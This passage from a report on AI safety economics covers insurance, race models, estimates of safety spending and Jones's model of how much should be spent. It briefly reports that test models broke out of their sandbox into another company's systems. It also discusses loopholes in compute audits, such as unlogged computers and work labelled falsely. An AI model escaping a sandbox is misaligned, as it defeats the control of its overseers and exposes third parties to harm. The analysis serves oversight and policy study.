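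### When insurers make firms safer

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for limited liability, because it turns a loss too large for a firm to pay into a premium it can afford. In an example from Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. This is closer to the expected harm of $10,000 and may discourage people from taking up an activity that isn't worth its risk.

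The effect on care depends on what the insurer can see. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to the uninsured person. It would take $500 off the insured person's premium, but only if the insurer noticed the improvement. If insurers cannot observe care at all, compulsory cover for the full loss removes the reason to be careful, because the firm pays the same premium whatever it does. An insurer can easily check whether a reactor has a backup pump, but checking how well the operators are trained is much harder.

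The law could instead require firms to own a minimum amount of assets. This doesn't weaken the incentives of the firms that qualify, but it may exclude firms that ought to operate. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage even if its expected damage is only $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would keep out an owner who could easily afford the $100,000.

Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect firms, refuse to cover careless ones, write safety codes, pay for research and lobby for stricter laws. US car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings. But insurers have also charged too little to win customers, and have helped firms avoid liability by meeting requirements only on paper or hiding information. Trout concludes that insurance can do most for safety when accidents are rare, very costly and harm people who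 are not the firm's customers. For other accidents, the market often already gives firms a reason to be careful.

Trout also argues that insurers are better than most firms at thinking about rare disasters. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This gives them an advantage over a startup with overconfident founders, but the standard is not very demanding for catastrophes. In the basic model, the accident still has a one-in-500 chance each year after the best amount of spending, which makes it rarer than the events the standard covers.

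For frontier AI, Trout found little sign that the largest developers are judgment-proof, and thinks overconfidence, competition and shared research are more important problems. This view is plausible for accidents that cost hundreds of millions or a few billion dollars. But at $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, more than any company could pay. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the company would not have to pay anything.

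Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement just by insuring itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

Insurers are unlikely to fill this role on their own. According to Trout, ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions then. Exclusions may encourage a company to be careful, because it would have to pay claims itself. But they do nothing about losses it could never pay, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to inspect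 the company for it.

### Safety research that helps rivals

A firm that could pay for all the harm it causes might still do too little safety research, because others can use the results. Suppose a new test for dangerous behaviour in AI models costs $10 million to develop and would save five companies $4 million each in losses. Together they would avoid $20 million of losses, but no company would pay for the test on its own if it expected the others to copy it.

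Competition makes this problem worse when the research is a large upfront cost. A company with the whole market can spread the cost over all its sales, while five rivals would each have to recover it from about a fifth of those sales. But the evidence from pollution control is mixed. Trout cites a 1986 study that found more spending on pollution control in industries with fewer, larger firms, and later work that contradicts it.

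*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may also delay entering a market, rather than race to enter it, so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. This can result in too few companies experimenting.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how the benefits of safety work are divided between a company that provides a language model and the businesses that use it. One example is competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies may then add safety training of their own before competing for customers. The provider's training helps every agency, but it suits their needs less well than their own training does.

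An agency's cost for each unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the agency's own safety training and n is the provider's, both measured in data points. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the agency's work. The rest of the formula describes how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases, and b is the penalty for too little training.

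The provider may invest too little because making its model safer raises the agencies' earnings, and it recovers only part of that gain through higher fees. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the provider has half the bargaining power and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, the provider invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry as a whole.

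The agencies themselves invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With five agencies whose services are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each does about 53% more safety training than would maximise industry profit.

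From society's point of view, however, the same agencies do about 3% less training than would be best, if we also count the benefit to consumers from lower prices and higher output. This measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, so the real shortfall would be larger.

Governments can respond by requiring a minimum level of safety or by subsidising the provider. In Tsoy's economic model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety training, but a very strict one can make the AI model unprofitable to offer. A subsidy avoids this problem, and the government could pay for part of it by taxing the businesses that benefit.

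Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It covers frequent, small failures that become rarer with more training data, and the agencies care about these failures because they bear the cost. The model gives no reason to expect companies to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm others.

When firms cannot keep the benefits of research to themselves, they can share the cost, as airlines do when they pool safety data. A shared reputation also gives them a reason to cooperate, and Trout expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole AI industry. But each company may still be tempted to leave the work to others, since it benefits from the industry's good name even if it does nothing.

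### Races to be first

Safety work can also take time, and in some markets most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

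Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival succeed is worth s · e, so the expected gain is d · s · e / μ. The cost is an extra chance d of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance at

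s = μ / (e · n)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make every team less safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
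| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team without this information has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average, whereas a leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. But knowing every team's capability is not always more dangerous than knowing only one's own. When μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams have a 42% chance of disaster if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

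Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it slightly safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to cut corners.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, that there is only one winner, and that no regulator or customer can punish a careless team. It also assumes, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. That paper considers a windfall clause, a promise by AI firms to share extremely large profits. It would make losing the race less harmful, much as lower enmity does in the formula.

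In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

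Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise brings the winner 100. Each of five equal firms has a 14% chance of winning safely, so it expects to gain 14 and lose 30, a net loss of 16. But if it drops out while the others continue, it still expects to lose 30. Staying in the race is therefore better for each firm, though all five would prefer that nobody raced. With only two firms, each would expect a net gain of 5 from racing.

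This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. Such appeals may also be good public relations, but in the model a firm can sincerely want rules that slow down every firm, including itself.

When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources, such as computing power, can make AGI safer as well as faster, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many, according to University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious government project can have a similar effect. Mergers reduce the pressure to race but bring the usual problems of monopoly.

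As Gan notes, each firm in this model chooses only once how to divide its resources. Real companies can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for this by modelling two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms can sometimes agree to pause without government involvement, but if capabilities are too far ahead of safety, both race. Faster progress in safety does not rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capabilities.

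When firms can respond to each other in this way, secrecy may be more dangerous than openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information did harm because teams could use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In a longer contest, firms can also use it to check that their rivals have slowed down, so the earlier result is not a general argument for secrecy.

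### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make products safer if customers can tell which ones are safe, as with Tsoy's travel agencies. According to the research Trout reviews, when products are similar and safety is visible, companies win customers by being safer, and may even spend more on safety than it is worth. When customers cannot judge safety, companies tend to spend too little on it. Independent tests can help, as crash ratings do for cars.

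Visibility does not help much when the victims are not customers. A business may pay more for an AI model that rarely gives bad advice, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Even where customers are at risk, the reward for safety can be small. Airline crashes are among the most visible accidents, yet in the United States airlines bore only a small fraction of the total cost of the harm.

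Competition is therefore most likely to help when failures are frequent and customers notice them. It is most likely to do harm when a rare disaster would affect everyone and the first company to finish gets most of the reward. Choi and colleagues add that companies are more likely to release products too early when their technologies are similar.

### The three mechanisms in the four technologies

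In aviation, competition was the strongest of the three causes, as Boeing's hurry to match Airbus with the 737 MAX showed, while shared data and insurance reduced the other two. In nuclear power, limited liability was the strongest, because a meltdown can cost far more than an operator can pay, and competition was weak as long as regulated utilities could pass their costs on to customers. In pharmaceuticals, patents let companies keep much of the benefit of their trials, and companies raced to sell first, but the approval system made that race a reason to finish safety tests quickly. In biosecurity, shared benefits were the main cause, and governments did not fully make up for the resulting under-investment, partly because voters gave them little credit for preparedness.

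## What is spent on AI safety

Frontier developers pay for most of the safety work on their own models but publish little about what it costs. The most detailed public figure is one company's estimate of how it used its computing power in a single week of July 2026. Outsiders otherwise have to infer spending from broken promises, leaked accounts and financial filings, or guess.

### What counts as safety work

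Developers usually count five kinds of work as AI safety. Alignment research aims to make models do what people intend. Testing checks for dangerous abilities and behaviour, ideally before release. Safeguards against misuse block requests such as those for help building a weapon. Monitoring means watching what models do while they work, and security includes protecting models from theft. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has a similar list and adds sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off environment while researchers study it.

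Much of this work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to solve alignment problems, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell. Businesses will pay more for a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts. Security protects the public from criminals who might steal a model, and it protects the company's lead over its rivals.

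A developer can report a large or a small safety budget without lying, depending on what it counts as safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. Almost any work on reliability could count as "safety-adjacent".

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing from July 13 to July 20, 2026. The company counted work such as alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

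The company's other figure, 12%, is the safety share of the research that AI carried out itself, as Soni reported for Reuters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) misread it as the share of all research computing used by AI-driven work. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the total, for example, the safety share of the other three-quarters would have to be 4% for the overall figure to be 6%.

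The company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it there was. If it used another 5% of research computing, counting all of it as safety would have raised the safety share to 11%, and counting half would have raised it to 8.5%.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic acknowledged that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher may spend a month studying how one small part of a model behaves and use very little computing power, while a training run can occupy many thousands of chips. The safety share of Anthropic's research staff could therefore be well above 6%.

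For the same reason, one week is a weak basis for a yearly figure. Suppose safety research uses 6 of a company's 100 units of computing power one week, and the next week the company starts a training run that adds 50 units. The safety share drops from 6% to 4%, although the company hasn't cut any safety work.

The 6% also excludes the computing power used to serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety research used 3% of the total. But the estimate probably also excludes the filters that check customers' requests for misuse, since these run as the model responds.

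Anthropic chose the week and classified the work itself. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make later estimates more credible.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power at the time, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members, after both of its leaders resigned.

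Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

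One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The difference matters a great deal at a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 5% of its 2023 total would be less than 0.2% of its total three years later, and 20% would be about 0.7%.

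OpenAI has since put money into other kinds of safety work. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the company introduced a system in August 2026 to monitor its riskiest work, and this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The figure resembles the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add about 2% to the total.

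The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wanted to strengthen its safeguards after models it was testing for hacking skills broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A pause like this may cost more money than a year of alignment research.

### Filings and staff

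Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its public share sale, although the document had about 80 pages on risks, including human extinction, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive", had unclear returns, and competed with computing power and expensive researchers for limited funds. It also said it believed the market would reward safety.

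The filings do give some totals with which safety spending could be compared. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), citing the public version of the prospectus, reports that it spent more than that in the first half of 2026, $8.95 billion.

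That sum covers both research and serving customers. If research accounted for between a third and two-thirds of it, and the July week was typical, Anthropic used about $180 million to $360 million worth of computing on safety research in six months, not counting salaries.

Data on staffing are even more limited. Mint's March 2026 opinion piece *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* put the number of people working to make AI companies' systems safe at "just a few hundred". Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees that September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator thezvi.

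A few hundred is a plausible estimate of the number of researchers who work full time on alignment and dangerous capabilities. It is probably too low if it is meant to include the people who run misuse filters, investigate abuse and guard the company's systems. Job titles don't reliably show who works on safety, because an engineer who builds tests for a new model may be looking for both dangerous behaviour and ordinary bugs.

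### How an audit could work

No other large developer appears to have published a safety share that could be compared with Anthropic's. If others did, outsiders would still need a method for checking the figures. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, mainly to verify an agreement under which companies would slow AI development by shifting computing power from building stronger models to serving customers.

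Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any other jobs it started. For a customer's request, the log would record the model, the amount of text processed, and the text, unless the customer's contract forbids storing it. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. It would use both AI and human judgement to sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. It would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

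Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might report before any slowdown:

| Use of computing power | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this example, 4 of the 68 points for research, about 6%, go to work that does not improve capabilities. That is close to Anthropic's figure, but the definitions differ. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if its main purpose is safety. Anthropic moved only the evenly balanced work to the capability side. The same company would therefore report a smaller safety share under Dean and Larsen's rule than under Anthropic's.

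The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects from the non-capability group, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. Random selection would make it hard to hide a large amount of capability work in that group. If capability work made up a fifth of the group's computing, the chance that none of it would appear among the 30 projects would be about 0.1%. If it made up only a twentieth, the chance would be 21%. This assumes that readers could recognise capability work from the company's own descriptions.

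An independent auditor would then check the report. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are capability work run on unlogged computers and capability work labelled as safety work. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditor. They would also like companies to include the figures in documents where false statements carry legal penalties, such as financial reports.

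An error of that size would be acceptable for their purpose. In their example of a slowdown, capability work falls from 66% of all computing power (including the 2% from customers) to 20%, which an auditor could hardly miss. But if the error is 6% of all computing power, it is larger than the whole 4% for other research. An auditor could then confirm that a company had slowed down, but could not tell whether it had doubled its safety research or abandoned it.

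### Governments and donors

Government AI safety institutes are small compared with the companies whose models they test. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best funded, had about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress has given its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, around $10 million a year. The European Union's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but it enforces the whole AI Act, and only some of them work on the most serious risks. That year it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help with those risks. These figures predate the alarm of 2026, so current budgets may be larger.

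The institutes can do useful work on these budgets partly because developers give them access to models that cost billions to build. Governments also fund some academic safety research through ordinary science grants, but this spending is hard to separate from funding for other computer science.

Donors probably spend more than governments. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and expects this to rise well beyond $1 billion next year if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Many of the new donors would then owe their wealth to the companies whose risks they were paying researchers to study. That might make some researchers reluctant to criticise those companies, although the funding would still let them work outside the companies.

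China has almost no independent funding of this kind, although Forbes counts 539 billionaires there. A 2016 law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly choose approved causes such as health and education. A second 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the security authorities supervise them. Before that law, many Chinese nonprofits received 80–90% of their money from abroad. Within a few years, they were getting about that share from domestic sources.

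Safety work in China therefore depends mainly on the state. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for roughly a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier safety, but it also builds models. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who already worked at universities and government-backed institutions. It has no budget of its own, so nobody can look up what it spends, and listing its spending as zero in an international comparison would be misleading.

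Chinese researchers also cost less than those in San Francisco, so a comparison in dollars exaggerates the gap in work done. ChinaTalk is more concerned about the kind of work that gets done. China has very few jobs like those at small Western nonprofits, where a young researcher can spend years on a question that neither the government nor any AI company yet considers important.

### A rough total

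Developers' own computing is the largest and least certain part of the total. At its spending rate in the first six months of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $18 billion on computing that year. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those figures came from a journalist's reporting, not a public filing. Google, Meta and xAI do not separate the computing costs of their frontier models from those of their other businesses. A reasonable but rough guess for the five companies' combined spending on computing in 2026 is $100 billion.

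| Part | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' computing | $700 million | $4 billion | A third to two-thirds of $100 billion goes to research, and 2% to 6% of that to safety |
| Developers' staff | $150 million | $1.5 billion | 300 people at $500,000 each, or 1,500 at $1 million |
| Governments | $100 million | $300 million | The institutes above, plus an allowance for smaller ones and research grants |
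| Donors | $250 million | $600 million | ChinaTalk's estimate for the West |
| **Total** | **$1.2 billion** | **$6.4 billion** | |

The high estimate assumes that every developer has Anthropic's safety share. The low estimate assumes that developers as a group have a third of that share, which is possible given what happened to OpenAI's pledge. Even the high estimate is only slightly more than the $5.9 billion the US government alone budgeted for civilian biodefence in 2013.

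Safety spending is often compared with the investment boom in AI, which gives a sense of scale but is a poor measure of the share of spending that goes to safety. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to figures that Fortune reported in October. Spending on AI safety would equal between 0.2% and 0.9% of that.

Most of those companies' new chips will not train frontier models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Other uses include ranking advertisements and running other companies' software. Capital spending also includes Amazon's warehouses, and much of it buys buildings and equipment that will last for years, while most safety spending pays for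 a single year's work. Dividing safety spending by capital spending therefore makes safety look more neglected than it is.

Comparing a single company's safety spending with its capital spending can make the company look too generous. Some developers rent most of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so the chips they use appear in another company's capital spending. A developer that rents would seem to spend heavily on safety relative to its own small purchases of buildings and chips. Research spending, or research computing, is a fairer denominator for both companies that rent and companies that buy, so Anthropic's 6% is more informative than any fraction of $740 billion.

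The total depends as much on definitions as on missing data. It excludes the filters that check customers' requests for misuse. If those filters use 4% of all computing power, as in Dean and Larsen's example, including them would add $4 billion and raise the high estimate to about $10 billion. Counting only work on catastrophic risks done outside the companies would reduce the total to less than $1 billion. Neither figure includes the cost of delay, such as OpenAI's two-week pause.

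## How much economic models say should be spent on AI safety

Even the high estimate of AI safety spending, about $6 billion a year, is 0.02% of US GDP. Some economists have tried to calculate how much should be spent, mostly by treating AI as a risk to life and putting a dollar value on that risk as a government would.

### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the simplest calculation. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within 20 years and each life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year for 20 years. US output is about $86,000 per person, so this is almost 6% of output every year, even if future generations are given no value.

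Jones compares this with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by working less and going out less, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In an earlier model, Jones and two colleagues estimated that people would pay as much as 28% of a year's output to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%.

The comparison is loose because the pandemic was short, people could see the danger, and staying at home protected the person who did it. Jones also says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Still, the pandemic response shows that a rich country will accept a large loss to avoid a risk of death below 1%.

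The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. How much to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

### The full model

In Jones's model, society spends a share x of its output on safety every year for T years, and then the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The chance that it happens is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · exp(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. This is the exponential curve from the basic model of safety spending, plus the risk that spending cannot remove. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent one year's output on the problem.

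Spending should stop when another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the risk it would remove. With Jones's assumptions about how people value consumption, that happens when

exp(αx) = α · φ · δ₀ · V · (1 − x)²

V is the value of a person's remaining life relative to consumption. The last factor is there because people mind a further sacrifice more when they have less left to consume.

In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's output would remove half of that half, and the horizon is ten years. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption, which falls to about 120 after allowing for the ten years' wait. These are some of the published results:

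| Change from the baseline | Best share of output per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
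| The horizon is 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was low, spending did little to reduce it, or both.

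### A problem with the units

The published spending shares do not fit the simple calculation. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years costs about $136,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The cost is about four times the benefit, so this level of spending cannot be optimal under that calculation.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures output in ten-year units, so one year's output counts as a tenth of a unit. But V is about 120 because a life is worth about 120 years of consumption, which is 12 ten-year units. The baseline therefore overstates the benefit of safety by a factor of ten.

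With V at 12, the right-hand side of the stopping rule is about 0.4 before any money is spent, and the left-hand side is 1, so the best amount to spend is zero. Even without the model, one can see this because spending a whole year's output, $86,000 a person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000. Spending is still justified only in the table row that counts a future generation, where the best amount is about 5% of output.

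The simulations have the same problem. Averaged over the ranges Jones used, the first dollar spent on safety would prevent only about 50 cents of expected harm. These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper, but Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, still gave the average as slightly more than 8%.

The correction doesn't show that current spending is enough. For a ten-year horizon, the published shares are correct for risks ten times as high as those stated, so a 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of output and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median risk estimates were 5% and 10%, depending on how the question was asked. Someone who accepts those estimates and Jones's other assumptions should still want enormous spending, but someone who puts the risk at 1% needs to look more closely at what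 the money would do.

### How effective the spending would be

Of the inputs to these models, the effectiveness of safety spending matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Economists have real evidence on the value of a life, and there are at least surveys about the risk, but Jones simply assumed a wide range for effectiveness. Developers can measure whether a technique makes a model deceive people less often, but nobody knows how much that lowers the chance of extinction.

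Jones's baseline is also very pessimistic about what spending can achieve. It implies that halving the removable risk would take about $3.1 trillion a year for ten years, and that $6 billion a year would remove little more than a thousandth of that risk. The next table uses the corrected units but keeps the baseline's ten-year horizon and 1% risk, half of which is removable.

| Yearly spending that would halve the removable risk | Best yearly spending | Share of US output |
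|---|---|---|
| $3.1 trillion (Jones's baseline) | $0 | 0% |
| $310 billion | $630 billion | 2.0% |
| $31 billion | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| $3.1 billion | $27 billion | 0.09% |

As safety spending becomes more effective, the best amount to spend first rises and then falls, because a cheap solution doesn't need much money. The best amount never gets far above 2% of output. Removing half of a 1% risk is worth about 6% of output a year for ten years, and Gordon and Loeb's ceiling limits the best amount to 37% of that, or about 2.2% of output a year.

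On these assumptions, $6 billion a year is too little if halving the removable risk would cost between about $550 million and about $1.3 trillion a year. That range is very wide, and the calculation counts only American lives. So Jones is probably right that the best amount is far above current spending, even though the published percentages are much too high for a 1% risk.

### Objections to spending so much

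Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, doubts the extinction risk itself. In *i think we will be ok*, he describes the argument for extinction as the claim that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it felt threatened by them. He replies that people have little reason to threaten something so valuable to them. His reply doesn't address the possibility that an AI might do great harm in pursuit of some other goal, and he agrees that malicious people could misuse AI well before it is superintelligent.

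Spending nothing would also be justified only if the risk were very small. If $31 billion a year could halve the removable risk, the first dollar would be worth spending whenever the total risk exceeded about 1 in 4,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, similarly concludes that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial investment in safety. But the investment is justified only if it works, as the first row of the table shows.

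Others question the value placed on a life. Gans reports that the economist Judy Chevalier looked at what societies spend on protection from asteroids and inferred a value of about $750,000 per life. In the $31 billion row, that would reduce the best amount to spend from $170 billion to about $50 billion. The inference has the same weakness as Chauncey Starr's work on accident records, because it assumes that people already spend the right amount on asteroid protection.

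A harder objection is that spending more may not make AI safer. Gans thinks the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. The main drawback would then be a longer wait for new products and medicines, which Jones's model leaves out because it takes economic growth as given. This loss could be large, since Jones found in an earlier article that if AI lowers mortality, it may be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it.

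Even if safety research works, it may not be able to use as much money as Jones recommends, which is at least 1% of US output, or $310 billion a year. That is about $200 million for each of 1,500 safety researchers, the number used in the high estimate of current staff costs. It is also roughly three times what the five leading developers together spend on computing. Much of the money would have to go to other things, such as securing data centres or preparing for engineered pandemics.

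The field could grow over a decade, and because AI already carries out some safety research, computing power may make up for part of the shortage of researchers. But in Jones's model, society spends the same share from the first year. Increasing the budget as researchers find useful work would waste less and produce evidence about effectiveness before most of the money was spent.

The money might also save more lives elsewhere. In the $31 billion row, the best programme costs about $1 million per American life it is expected to save. If it protected everyone in the world equally, it would cost about $40,000 per life, which is still eight times the roughly $5,000 that GiveWell's recommended charities need to save one. This comparison is a good argument for giving those charities more, but a weaker one against spending on AI safety, because the charities could not spend $170 billion a year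 at the same low cost per life, and governments that spent less on AI safety would be unlikely to give them the savings. The comparison also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

The developer in Gan's model starts with 5% of its computing power in safety research. Gan asks whether any increase should come from the 45% that serves customers or the 50% that goes to capability research. The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, and a catastrophe means that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance of one in any month is

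λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · exp(−S)

F is how capable the models are, Ḟ is how fast they are improving, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the risk from having models that capable in use, so it accumulates over time. The second, k, is the risk from each further advance. Safety knowledge reduces both, and an increase of 0.69 in S halves all later risk.

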